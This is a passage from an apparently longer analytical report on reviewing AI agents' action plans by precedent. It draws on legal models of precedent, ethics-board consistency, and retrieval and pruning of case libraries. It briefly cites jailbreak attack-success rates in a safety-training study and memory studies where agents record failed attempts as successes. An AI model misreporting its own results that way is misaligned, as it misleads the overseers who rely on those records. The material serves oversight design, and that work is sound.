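Accuracy here means agreement with what the moderators did, or with the average rating from the earlier group. The experiment therefore shows that past cases help newcomers reproduce a community's decisions, including its unwritten habits, but it can't show that those decisions were good. A new reviewer with access to past rulings might likewise learn what the company's engineers approve in practice, along with any bad habits they have.

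Past cases helped least in r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask others to judge their personal conflicts. Chen and Zhang guess that this is because its moderators tolerate so much ambiguous material that there was less for precedent to clear up.

After reading the past cases, participants also gave their own final decision, which did not have to follow the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions from written rules. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat the rules by 20 points. So a reviewer who can see Ruling A but doesn't have to follow it may be no more consistent than one who can't see it, though the samples were so small that a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

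Operators should be wary of copying the third step. When a new plan involves deleting a shared copy, a majority vote can let three approvals for deleting unshared copies outweigh Ruling B, which denied permission to delete a copy that another team was using. Under Horty's models, the three approvals would not constrain this decision because none of them involved a shared copy.

Cases may also help in training. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, fine-tuned small open models to reason about harmful requests, using either long safety rules or short rules with illustrative cases. On one 8-billion-parameter model, an automated attack succeeded 38.0 percent of the time after training with the long rules and 30.5 percent after training with short rules and cases. Their full method, CADA, added reinforcement learning and lowered the rate to 20.4 percent,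 while the model answered slightly more safe requests than before. The results suggest that models can generalize better from cases than from a long list of rules. However, the study didn't directly test authorization rulings. Its cases were teaching examples that didn't bind later decisions, and its tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests. Two reviewers could both do well on such tests and still disagree about whether "non-production" covers the bookings copy.

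### Ethics boards and their local precedents

Reviewers who rely on their own past decisions can also become less consistent with reviewers elsewhere. The clearest example is institutional review boards, the committees at American universities and hospitals that review research on people before it begins. Their work resembles plan review because they read a description of a proposed study and decide whether it may go ahead.

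The boards apply the same federal regulations but reach very different results. In 2003 McWilliams and colleagues described how 31 boards reviewed one genetic study. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), the boards' estimates of the risk ranged from minimal to high. Seven boards gave the study a quick review and 24 gave it a full one.

Researchers often blame such differences on uneven staffing and training. Stark (2011), in *Behind Closed Doors*, found another cause, which the book calls local precedents. Stark, a sociologist, observed the meetings of three boards and interviewed the chairs of many more. According to the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Stark found that members compared a new study with studies their board had already decided, and rarely worked from the broad regulations. Each board had decided different studies. In an interview with Inside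 Higher Ed, Stark discussed a made-up proposal to test whether employers screened former convicts by race. Eighteen boards reviewed it, and their responses were very different.

Local precedents could make a board's own decisions consistent, but only while its members remembered them. Stark argued that boards with high turnover are likely to treat similar studies differently over time, while boards with stable membership tend to settle into fixed habits and look for a narrower range of problems. An analyst at Ohio State University quoted in *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022) said that some inconsistency always remains, even within one board.

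Written records help boards remember past decisions, but boards have found them hard to produce afterwards. A consortium at the University of Pennsylvania tried several ways of summarizing old decisions for use as precedents. None of the summaries were quick to write, valid, searchable and comprehensive all at once, so the team concluded that boards should write them during the review. For AI plans, the reviewer should likewise fill in the record of Ruling A while making the decision. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* also recommends checking that old judgments were ethically justifiable before using them as a guide. Without that check, better records would make it easier for a board to repeat its mistakes.

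Some ethicists doubt that boards should aim for so much consistency. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) argues that it is better to leave boards some discretion, because a procedure strict enough to guarantee consistency would exclude morally relevant facts. Precedent can allow for that discretion if reviewers are free to distinguish new cases from past ones. *Managing What You Can’t Measure* reasonably proposes that a board should decide similar issues alike over time, or justify the difference by the facts or by a new ethical argument.

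### Separate libraries in separate organizations

Suppose a second company adopts the deletion class word for word. Its first borderline plan is to delete a copy of customer data that another team is using. The reviewer refuses, citing only the customer records (c1). Under the reason model, later reviewers at that company must also refuse a plan to delete an unshared copy like the one in Ruling A. The first company must approve the same plan. Each precedent library is internally consistent, but the two contradict each other because of which plan came first and what one reviewer wrote.

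Such differences between companies' rulings often do no harm. Companies can reasonably take different risks with their own data, and the second may have worse backups. The differences matter more to outsiders. A customer of both companies gets different protection for the same records, for reasons unrelated to the records. An agent that works for both companies, or whose developer trained it on one company's rulings, may keep proposing plans that the other refuses.

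A single reviewer for everyone would remove the contradiction, but the medical experience is discouraging. NeuroNEXT, a network of about 25 medical centers, agreed to use one central board. It needed 57 separate agreements to do so, according to the National Academies, and some people still wanted their own board to approve the first study. Local institutions were understandably cautious, because they remained legally responsible for the research. A company whose data an agent might delete will probably be just as cautious about relying on an outside reviewer.

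Sharing rulings is easier. The University of Otago in New Zealand hosts a public archive of ethics applications, and Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, keeps a bank of decisions for its own staff. Stark noted that researchers hesitate to share current plans because they want to protect their ideas. Companies would also worry that a detailed ruling could show an attacker where they keep their backups. They could share the factors, outcome and reason without the names and storage locations.

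An outside approval should be persuasive at most, because the receiving company can't easily check the facts behind it. A reviewer at the second company could read Ruling A, notice the condition about separate storage, and check where their own company stores its snapshots. Outside refusals could have more influence, particularly when they protect people outside both companies.

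## When to rely on a past ruling and when to investigate afresh

To investigate a borderline plan properly, a reviewer may have to trace a snapshot to its storage, read access logs and ask other teams what they use. Relying on a past ruling can save some of this work. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1921 that judges' labor would increase "almost to the breaking point" if they had to reopen every past decision in every case. But a reviewer who relies on a past ruling may misjudge the new plan if it differs from the old one in a way that matters.

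Two formal models of courts show when that risk is worth taking. A reviewer of AI plans faces much the same choice as the judges in those models.

### A line with an unknown limit

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) places the activities that a court might have to judge on a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing risk. The court wants to permit everything below a safe limit on the line and forbid everything above it, but doesn't know where the limit is. It knows only *W*, the riskiest activity it has investigated and found permissible, and *R*, the least risky one it has investigated and found impermissible.

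One of their examples is a series of US Supreme Court decisions on punitive damages, which a wrongdoer pays as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. In 1991 the Court accepted punitive damages of four times the compensation, and in 1993 it indicated that ten times would be acceptable. It rejected ratios of 500 in 1996 and 145 in 2003. On those four decisions alone, *W* was 10, *R* was 145, and every ratio in between was undecided.

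In the model, cases arrive at random, one per period. The court can investigate a case at cost *C*, which reveals whether the activity is permissible. Or it can decide by analogy with *W* or *R*, which costs nothing but may produce an error costing *L*. The court learns only by investigating, so only investigated cases can move *W* or *R*.

Suppose an operator scores the risk of deletion plans from 0 to 1. Ruling A, which approved deleting the bookings copy, is at *W* = 0.2. Ruling B, which refused to let the agent delete a copy that another team was using, is at *R* = 0.8. The limit is equally likely to be anywhere between these two scores, and for now the reviewer cares only about the plan at hand.

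If the reviewer approves a plan at *x* without investigating, the approval is wrong when the limit is below *x*. The chance of that is (*x* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*), so the expected cost of the shortcut is *L* times that fraction. The reviewer should investigate when this is more than *C*. The same reasoning applies to refusals near *R*, so the reviewer investigates plans between

*a* = *W* + (*C*/*L*)(*R* − *W*) and *b* = *R* − (*C*/*L*)(*R* − *W*).

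With *C* = 1, this gives:

| Situation | Approve by analogy | Investigate | Refuse by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs 10 | 0.2 to 0.26 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.8 |
| An error costs 100 | 0.2 to 0.206 | 0.206 to 0.794 | 0.794 to 0.8 |
| An error costs 10, after a reviewer investigates a plan at 0.5 and approves it | 0.5 to 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.77 to 0.8 |

At 0.26, the chance of a wrong approval is 10 percent, so if an error is 10 times as bad as having to investigate, guessing and investigating are equally good on average. If an error is 100 times as bad, the reviewer can accept only a 1 percent chance of one, and each past ruling covers very little beyond its own facts.

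The new ruling at 0.5 halves the range that needs investigation. If plans are spread evenly along the whole line and an error counts as a loss of 10, a reviewer with no past rulings has an average loss of 0.90 per plan from investigations and errors. The average falls to 0.54 with Rulings A and B, and to 0.27 with the third ruling. Nearly all of that reduction comes from plans that the investigated rulings settle outright. Guessing near the edges adds little, since a reviewer with Rulings A and B who investigated every open plan would have an average loss of 0.60.

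Baker and Mezzetti use a model based on the harm errors cause to explain why courts extend some precedents further than others. Under the mailbox rule in contract law, an acceptance takes effect when it is posted. Courts have made few exceptions to this rule, even though it fits some situations badly. The model suggests this is because people who dislike the rule can write a different one into their contract, so its errors do little harm. Baker and Mezzetti also apply the model to a supervisor who must decide which grievances to send to a manager, which is fairly close to what a reviewer of AI plans does.

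### What one investigation is worth later

The calculation so far leaves out later plans. In the full model, the court also counts what an investigation will save on those plans, so it investigates more.

For a plan at 0.25, with *C* = 1 and *L* = 10, the expected loss from approving by analogy is 0.83. This is less than the loss of 1 from investigating, so a reviewer who ignores future plans approves it. But investigating would on average narrow the gap between *W* and *R* from 0.60 to about 0.51, which reduces the expected loss on each later plan by about 0.08. By the third later plan, the total reduction exceeds the extra 0.17 lost by investigating. An operator who expects hundreds of similar deletions should therefore investigate early plans even when the current plan alone doesn't justify it, but an operator who is about to shut down the staging server should not.

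Even a court that cares a great deal about the future leaves some open cases uninvestigated. For a plan just above *W*, the court has almost no chance of error and almost nothing to learn, but investigating still costs *C*. In the model, reviewers therefore always rely on precedent to some extent, even if no one orders them to.

### Why similar plans can get different answers

Suppose *W* is 0.2, *R* is 0.8, and the penalty for an error is 10. A reviewer refuses a plan at 0.75 by analogy with Ruling B. Later, another reviewer investigates a plan at 0.5 and approves it. If a plan identical to the first then arrives, it falls in the new range for investigation. If the limit turns out to be 0.78, the reviewer approves the plan, and this engineer can make the deletion that the first engineer was refused.

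Baker and Mezzetti illustrate this with children who trespass and hurt themselves in a sand pit. A court has held the owner liable for injuries to preschoolers who got past a badly maintained fence, but not to drunken teenagers who got past a tall fence and warning signs. By analogy with the preschoolers, it would also hold the owner liable if ten-year-olds climbed a fairly good fence. The court then investigates a case in which eleven-year-olds climbed a similar fence, and finds the owner not liable. The ten-year-olds' case is now closer to one the owner won, so the court would rule against them.

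They prove that such reversals have a positive probability whenever the court still investigates some cases. The reversals look unfair, but without them the court would repeat a guess after learning that it was probably wrong. In the published version, Baker and Mezzetti (2012) add that inconsistencies become less likely as the court learns.

The record of a ruling should therefore state whether the reviewer investigated the plan or decided it by analogy. If the operator filed the first refusal at 0.75 as an ordinary precedent, later reviewers could be forced to repeat it under Horty's models, although nobody had investigated the facts. A decision by analogy belongs in the log, but it shouldn't bind anyone or change *W* or *R*.

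### Errors that nobody has reason to correct

A guess at the midpoint of the gap between *W* and *R* is wrong half the time, so the average loss is *L*/2. If *C* is less than *L*/2, as it is when *C* = 1 and *L* = 10, some investigations are always worthwhile, and the court gradually narrows the gap around the limit. Reviewers still make occasional mistakes near the edges of the gap.

If *C* is more than *L*/2, an investigation is worthwhile only for what it teaches, and there is less to learn as the gap narrows. Following the paper's derivation, the court investigates a case at the midpoint only if

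*C* < *L*/2 + *δL*(*R* − *W*) / 8(1 − *δ*),

where *δ* is the weight it gives to a cost one period from now. With *C* = 6, *L* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, it stops once the gap is about 0.09 wide. Suppose *W* is then 0.50 and *R* is 0.58. From now on the court permits everything up to 0.54 and forbids the rest. If the true limit is 0.57, it will wrongly forbid everything between 0.54 and 0.57 for good.

Cameron and Kornhauser, in *Learning the Law Together*, reach a similar result with a newer model, in which a judge who finds it burdensome to process cases stops learning early and leaves some of them wrongly decided. So an operator who finds an error in a precedent library can't conclude that reviewers were careless, because the effort of finding it earlier might have outweighed the harm it caused. But once software can check snapshots and access logs in seconds, *C* falls, and questions that reviewers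 had sensibly left alone may be worth reopening.

### When outcomes don't follow a simple order

Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, object that placing cases on a line with a single limit makes each precedent far too informative. In Baker and Mezzetti's model, for example, one approval at 0.5 settles every case below 0.5. Real facts are less orderly. Suppose reviewers have approved deleting a one-day-old staging copy and a 60-day-old one. A 31-day-old copy looks safe by comparison, but it may be the month-end copy that the finance team uses for its accounts.

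In their model, cases still have positions on a line, but each also has an outcome, a number that a court learns only by hearing the case in full. The court should permit the activity if the number is above zero and prohibit it if the number is below zero. A number far from zero means the right answer is clear and a mistake would be serious. Along the line, the outcomes follow a Brownian motion, a random path with many small ups and downs. Cases with similar facts therefore tend to have similar outcomes, but a surprising outcome can occur anywhere on the line.

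If a court has heard cases at *l* and *r*, its best guess for a case at *p* between them is on the straight line that joins the two known outcomes. The variance, which measures how far the truth may be from that guess, is

*σ*²(*p* − *l*)(*r* − *p*)/(*r* − *l*),

where *σ*² describes how irregular the area is. This is zero at either precedent and greatest halfway between them. Suppose the outcome was +3 at 0.2, a clear approval, and −1 at 0.8, a narrow refusal, and that *σ*² is 40:

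| Position of the new plan | Expected outcome | Standard deviation | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +2.7 | 1.4 | 2% |
| 0.50 | +1.0 | 2.4 | 34% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 2.1 | 50% |

A new case outside the range of past cases has a precedent on only one side, and uncertainty grows without limit as its facts get further from that precedent. The judge also has to know how quickly outcomes worsen as the facts become more extreme. For a case between two precedents, the judge needs only the nearest precedent on each side, not this trend.

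This suggests that a model reviewer could handle plans that lie between two investigated ones, at least where the chance of a wrong approval is tiny. Plans more extreme than anything on file should go to someone who understands the system well enough to judge where the trend leads.

Exceptions also accumulate in this model. Suppose a court has permitted two activities and then hears a case that falls between them. More often than not, it permits that one too, and lower courts carry on as before. If it forbids the activity, lower courts must also forbid a range of cases around it, and they have two new boundaries to remember. Later cases can move these boundaries, but their number never falls. A precedent library will probably grow in the same way, as a short permission to delete staging copies gains exceptions for month-end copies, shared copies and copies under audit.

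The operator can give reviewers a short summary of the current boundaries, but should also keep the rulings. Callander and Clark point out that the summary is enough to decide current cases, but not to work out where the boundaries should move after the next full hearing.

They also find that the higher court eventually stops hearing cases in every area, while it still has gaps in its knowledge. It keeps hearing them for longer in irregular areas, where analogy misleads lower courts more often.

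### Choosing plans for full review

Suppose a senior engineer has time to investigate one deletion plan a week, and other reviewers decide the rest by analogy. The obvious choices seem to be the most borderline plan, which the other reviewers are most likely to get wrong, and the most novel plan, which they know least about.

Callander and Clark show that the best plan to investigate is usually neither the closest call nor the most novel plan. In the table above, the closest call is at 0.65. Reviewers would get it wrong half the time, but its outcome is likely to be fairly near zero, so their mistakes would tend to be mild. The most novel plan between the two precedents is at 0.5. Its outcome could be far from the guess, but the decision to approve it is more likely to be right. The most useful plan to investigate is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.65, because the engineer wants to prevent errors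 that are both likely and serious. The closest call and the most novel plan coincide only if the known outcomes are equally far from zero, which almost never happens.

Investigating a plan is useful mainly because the ruling helps reviewers judge similar plans. The engineer may therefore investigate a plan whose answer already seems fairly clear, to learn exactly how safe it is. For plans between two precedents, a rough rule is to start halfway and move toward the one that was decided more narrowly. To explore beyond the riskiest approval on file, the engineer should choose a plan risky enough that it will likely be refused. Reviewing such a plan does no harm because the agent hasn't carried it out.

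The model assumes cases are spread evenly along the line. If most deletion plans in practice are near 0.3, a full review there may be worth more than one at 0.6, even though each mistake it prevents would be smaller.

Choosing the plans that will teach the most is different from protecting the plan at hand. Lower courts have to decide every case, so they permit an activity if that is the better guess. But a reviewer who is only 66 percent sure that a deletion is safe should not approve it. If the engineer has no time to examine the plan, the reviewer can refuse it or ask the agent for a safer one.

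### How well the assumptions fit AI plans

| Question | Baker and Mezzetti | Callander and Clark | AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the facts relate to the right answer? | There is one limit on a line | Outcomes vary irregularly along a line | Several factors matter, and some interact |
| What does a full review reveal? | Whether the activity is permissible | The exact outcome | Usually the right answer, but reviewers make mistakes |
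| What does an error cost? | The same every time | More when the right answer was clear | Usually far more for a wrong approval |
| Do identical cases recur? | Almost never | Almost never | Often, when an agent repeats a task |

The last row makes precedent more valuable for agents than for courts, because one investigation can serve for every repeat. (Both models also assume that the right answers never change, which isn't true when tools and backups do.)

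The cost of errors matters more. In the earlier example, a full review costs $20, a wrong refusal $100 and a wrong approval $20,000. With *W* at 0.2 and *R* at 0.8, the reviewer should approve by analogy only up to 0.2006, but can refuse by analogy from 0.68 upward. The refusal therefore extends 200 times as far as the approval. If a full review cost $150 instead, reviewers would eventually stop investigating and refuse nearly everything that was still open, and almost all the permanent errors would be wrong refusals.

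Both models also assume that a full review gets the right answer. Baker and Mezzetti say that occasional mistakes would cancel out over time and so would not change their main results. But mistakes can cancel out only if later reviewers treat *W* as evidence and keep checking some plans below it. If they treat *W* as settled, one mistaken approval at 0.7 authorizes everything up to 0.7, even if the true limit is 0.4. The second model is safer here because an approval has less influence on plans further away.

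The hardest assumption to satisfy is that plans can be ranked by risk on a single scale. It isn't obvious, for example, whether deleting a shared copy with a snapshot is riskier than deleting an unshared copy without one. Horty's models don't need such a scale, so an operator could use them to find the plans that past rulings settle, then use the cost models to decide how much effort to spend investigating the rest.

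Another difference is that an agent or its user may influence which cases arise by choosing what to propose. Operators can choose cases too. Courts usually can't rule on hypothetical cases, partly because these lack the context of real ones, but an operator can build a test copy, let the agent delete it and see what breaks.

### Small steps or general rules

Many lawyers think courts should make law in small steps, each tied to a real dispute. Edward Levi (1948) described judges as discovering legal rules while working out which cases are similar. Cass Sunstein (1999) defended what he called minimalism, in which a court settles the case before it and leaves much else undecided, particularly when it knows little about the consequences of a broader ruling.

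The two models support part of this. In Baker and Mezzetti's full model, a court near the end of its learning relies on precedent more as its uncertainty falls, as Sunstein would recommend. Earlier on, there is no steady pattern, and the best course can alternate between small and large steps. Callander and Clark think the right breadth for a ruling depends on where the case lies relative to earlier ones, and that courts should be readier to take small steps when they enter a new area. For an operator, this means writing narrow reasons for the first few rulings on a new kind of plan, and broader ones when a plan lies between earlier rulings that were investigated.

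In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, Schauer argues against the idea that a real case is a good starting point for a rule. A judge who decides a case also makes law for many future cases, and has to imagine what those will be like. The present case is more vivid than the future ones, so the judge tends to assume they resemble it. The need to reach a fair result for the particular parties makes this worse.

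One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 decision that made it very hard for American public officials to win libel suits. The Supreme Court had almost no experience with libel. An Alabama official had sued over criticism connected with the civil rights movement, and Schauer doubts that the Court would have adopted so strict a rule on less dramatic facts. No other country adopted the rule in the following 40 years. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court set a standard for expert witnesses after seeing one who blamed a manufacturing defect for the failure of a bald, badly repaired tire. The Court had no serious data on how many experts were that bad. Schauer admits that these examples may themselves be unrepresentative.

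Schauer expects courts to be slow to correct their mistakes, although the usual defense is that they do so in later cases. Once a rule makes the answer clear, people have little reason to go to court over it, even if the answer is wrong. The cases that reach court are mostly at the rule's edges. A rule that works 99 percent of the time may then look bad to judges who see only the other 1 percent, and they may change it for the worse.

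This objection applies with some force to plan review. If Ruling A lets similar plans skip investigation, nobody looks closely at those plans again unless something goes wrong, and reviewers see only the unusual ones. The objection also exposes a gap in the formal models, which assume the decision-maker knows how much a precedent reveals about other cases. A reviewer who wrongly thinks the bookings copy is typical will extend Ruling A too far, whatever the formula recommends.

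Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts much of this but argues that common-law judges' habits partly correct the bias. A judge who must search for precedents and analogies sees several sets of facts before writing a rule. If the old rule gives a bad result today, the judge will usually find at least one case where it gave a good one. Analogies also tend to keep new rules narrow, which limits the damage from a biased ruling. Sherwin concedes, though, that a narrower inquiry may make the bias worse.

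Sherwin offers no data, and the benefit comes more from the search than from the precedent the judge finds. A reviewer may get this benefit from reading five past rulings on staging copies, but will not get it from a single match and an instruction to follow it. The benefit is also weakest for the first ruling on a new kind of plan, when there is little to read.

Rachlinski argues in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* that neither cases nor legislation is always the better source of law. Appeals courts are further from the emotions of a trial. Courts in different places can also try different answers, so poor rulings lose influence as lawyers and judges identify better ones. The US Supreme Court is more exposed to lasting error because there is no court of equal rank to compare it with. An operator with one central reviewer has the same problem, which strengthens the case for a second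 reviewer.

Schauer's remedies are compatible with small steps. Courts can wait until they have seen several cases before making a rule, and until then give narrow reasons or none. For larger questions, Schauer suggests that agencies or committees may do better because they can study many cases at once. Courts find that difficult, but an operator with complete logs can do it in an afternoon. Before turning Ruling A into a general permission, someone could randomly sample 200 past deletion plans, apply the proposed wording to each, and investigate any result that looks doubtful.

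Some improvements will not come from individual rulings. Rachlinski notes that courts tend to focus on the conduct of the people in front of them, while legislatures look at the surrounding conditions. Similarly, a reviewer asked about one deletion will consider whether this agent checked the snapshot. A 48-hour delay on all deletions, like the one Railway extended after the PocketOS accident, might prevent more harm than any number of careful rulings, but a reviewer who can only approve or refuse one plan has no occasion to propose it.

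## Finding the right case in a growing library

A past ruling saves work only if the reviewer can find it. A reviewer can read every ruling in a library of ten, but in a library of ten thousand, software has to pick out a handful. The reviewer will probably never learn what the software missed. If it misses Ruling B, which barred the agent from deleting a copy that another team was using, the reviewer may approve a deletion that the ruling already forbids.

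### From a plan to a short list

Retrieval usually takes four steps:

1. The software represents the plan in a form it can compare with stored rulings. This can be the plan's own words, a list of factors, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It scores every ruling for similarity to the plan and keeps the best 50 or so.
3. A slower method, often a language model, reads those 50 and ranks them.
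4. The reviewer receives the top few, with their facts, reasons and conditions.

The last step requires deciding how many rulings to pass on. Chen and Zhang supplied 15 past cases for each decision in their moderation experiment and also estimated how shorter lists would have performed. Lists of one or three cases gave erratic results, partly because some contained no case with the right outcome. Accuracy leveled off at three to five cases for some groups and was still rising at ten for r/Games, though the differences between neighboring list lengths were not statistically significant. For AI plans, a sensible minimum is the closest approval and the closest refusal.

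### Same words, different case

Suppose the agent has copied the bookings table again, this time to test a new color scheme, and now proposes to delete the copy. The access logs show that the analytics team has started using the copy (c2), but the agent's description doesn't mention that. Suppose also that whoever filed Ruling B described the plan in quite different words.

| | Description | Words in common with the new plan | Factors |
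|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | Delete the copy of the bookings table from the staging server after the color test | | p1, p2, c1, c2 |
| Ruling A (approved) | Delete the copy of the bookings table from the staging server after the layout test | 11 of 13 | p1, p2, c1 |
| Ruling B (refused) | Drop the reservations replica on the QA host, which the analytics team still queries | 1 of 23 | p1, p2, c1, c2 |

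A search that counts shared words returns Ruling A, which doesn't settle whether the new plan is authorized. A search by factors returns Ruling B, under which the reviewer must refuse the plan.

An embedding would improve on counting words, since it should place "reservations replica" fairly close to "copy of the bookings table". But embeddings depend heavily on wording. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched 117,088 competition mathematics problems for reworded versions of the same problem, among decoys that kept the words but changed the mathematics. With light rewording, two commercial-grade embedding models put the true match in the top ten at least 95 percent of the time, but put it first only 12.2 and 8.6 percent of the time. With heavy rewording, neither model ever put it first. In one case, a decoy with a single reversed inequality sign scored 0.860 for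 similarity, while the true match scored 0.821 and came fourth.

The second test had no decoys meant to fool the search. It used 336 records of agents doing simulated household tasks, and the search had to find a record of the same kind of task. When the match also had to involve a different object and a different container, the best model put a correct record first 11.0 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent for a random choice. When the objects could be the same, the same model did so 75.4 percent of the time.

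The third step of retrieval can repair some of this. Language models that reread the top ten household records closed 43 to 76 percent of the gap between how often a correct record was in the top ten and how often it came first. In mathematics, they closed 5 to 63 percent of the gap. Rashid and Kellis also found that two servers running the same embedding model gave significantly different top tens for heavily reworded problems, so two reviewers with apparently identical software might see different precedents.

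Relying on a person's memory instead of the software wouldn't remove the bias. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), people also tend to recall cases that look similar, even though, when comparing cases, they prefer analogies based on deeper relationships.

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested retrieval for deciding whether to allow an agent's action. A command that uploads usage statistics can look the same as one that steals data, because only the destination differs. For such actions, copying the verdict on the most similar past action was right only about 58 percent of the time. Accepting only very close matches did not help, because the misleading matches were very close too. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even a correct past decision makes a violation on a similar item more likely.

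Searching by factor avoids much of the problem if someone checks the access logs and records c2 before searching. *Field-Aware Agent Skill Retrieval* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compared whole-text search with a method that scores each field of a stored entry separately, and the separate scoring held up better as the collection grew. Training the search on correct matches also helps. In *CaseFacts* (2026), which tests whether software can find the US Supreme Court decision relevant to a legal claim, searches ranked the most relevant case first more often after such training.

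### Why more rulings can make the library worse

Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI in which programs solve new problems by adapting the solutions to old ones. In the 1990s, researchers in the field noticed that as a program's collection of cases grew, searching it could take more time than the retrieved cases saved. They called this the swamping problem. Computers are now fast enough that search time is a minor concern for most operators, but irrelevant matches still take up space on the reviewer's short list.

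Meanwhile, each new ruling tends to add less. Suppose that after Rulings A and B, a reviewer approves a plan with p1, p2, p3 and c1 in Ruling D. Under Horty's result model, Ruling D settles nothing that Ruling A had not already settled, but it appears in most searches that find Ruling A. After five or six such approvals, a search that lists only five rulings may leave out Ruling B.

Li (2026) measured a similar effect with skills, which are stored instructions for particular tasks, in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. Two GPT-4o models chose the right skill more than 90 percent of the time from a library of up to 20, but only about 20 percent of the time from a library of 200. Similar skills caused much of the drop in accuracy. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when the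 library held ten skills and a look-alike for each.

The newer *Skill-Use* (2026) found a milder effect. Accuracy dropped when a library grew from one skill to ten but changed little from ten to 30. Most failures came from using no skill at all, which for a reviewer would mean doing an unnecessary full review. But the test library held randomly chosen skills, whereas nearly all rulings on one authorization class closely resemble one another. Li's preliminary remedy was to have the model choose a category and then a skill within it. A precedent library could do the same by separating rulings on shared data from the rest.

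### Deleting what other rulings already cover

The obvious remedy is to delete the least useful cases. One early measure of a case's usefulness was

utility = (how often the program uses it × average saving) − cost of matching.

If keeping a ruling adds $100 a year in search costs and irrelevant matches, a ruling that saves a $20 review 50 times a year is worth a net $900 a year. A ruling that saves only one review a year loses $80, but it may be the only one of its kind.

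Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, therefore proposed asking what else in the library could do a case's job. A case's coverage is the set of problems it can solve. Since nobody can list every future problem, they used the stored cases as a sample and checked which of them each case could solve. Here is the method applied to four rulings under the result model, where A2 is a second approval with the same factors as Ruling A:

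| Ruling | Factors | Outcome | Other rulings that give the same answer | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p1, p2, c1 | Approved | A2 | Support |
| A2 | p1, p2, c1 | Approved | A | Support |
| D | p1, p2, p3, c1 | Approved | A and A2 | Auxiliary |
| B | p1, p2, c1, c2 | Refused | None | Pivotal |

The program deletes auxiliary cases first, because another case covers everything they cover and more. Support cases within a group are interchangeable, so the program can then delete all but one from each group. It deletes spanning cases next, which link areas that other cases cover, and pivotal cases last. In the example, the operator would delete Ruling D and then either A or A2, and the two remaining rulings would settle the same plans as the original four.

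Smyth and Keane tested this on a program that valued houses. It started with 50 cases that could solve all 160 test problems, learned new ones, and deleted one whenever it reached a limit of 75. With their deletion method, it could still solve every problem at the end. It could solve 80 percent when it deleted the cases with the lowest utility, and 86 percent when it deleted cases at random. By their analysis, 27 of the original 50 cases were enough.

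That program could not value a house without a suitable case. A plan reviewer who finds no precedent can still investigate, so losing a pivotal ruling means that a full review is needed each time the question comes up. How often it comes up therefore matters more for plans than it did for houses. In *Remembering Why to Remember*, Leake and Wilson (2000) make the related point that a compact library with good coverage may still perform badly when some problems are much more common than others.

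The method also protects some mistakes. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* found the method sensitive to noisy cases. If Ruling C (the refusal that contradicted Ruling A) was a mistake, no sound ruling would support its outcome, so it would count as pivotal and be among the last deleted. An operator should resolve contradictions before deleting anything. Deleting A2 also discards evidence that a second reviewer agreed with the first, although a note on Ruling A could record the agreement.

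### Keeping bad records out

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store their own work and consult it later. They tested three agents: one answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong.

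| What the agent kept | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records that had led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

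The figures are success rates. The agent did worse when it stored every attempt than when it stored nothing new, because it copied an error, stored the result and then copied it again. To confirm this, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the stored outputs replaced by correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the improvement grew over the run for the agent that stored every attempt.

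Deletion helped only when the agent had a reliable way to tell good results from bad. When a model judged the results, deleting records that seemed to have led to poor ones cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. Deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved was safer and, with the strict check, shrank the medical agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Deleting seldom-used rulings from a precedent library is still risky, because a refusal that comes up once a year may prevent an accident.

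When a reviewer files a ruling, the operator has no known correct answer to check it against, and an agent's own report of success is a poor substitute. On shopping tasks in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), more than half of the memories labeled as successes came from failed attempts. Agreement between two judges is a better check. In Yang's system, letting a model consult its own past verdicts raised its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Storing only the verdicts on which two judges agreed raised it from about 70 to 84 percent, and the share of stored verdicts that were correct rose from 70 to 97 percent. These results come from replayed collections of actions, so live traffic may be harder. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests a probation period in which new entries wait for further checks. During that period, a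 ruling could inform reviewers without binding them.

Operators should also be careful about deleting a ruling because something went wrong after a reviewer used it. Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Sleep*, built a memory that regularly deletes records associated with failure. It usually improved performance, but on one long, difficult conversation it deleted 43 percent of its records and scored 19.5 points below a system that kept everything. The designers assumed that a record involved in a failure had caused it, but sometimes the task was just hard.

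### How courts keep case law searchable

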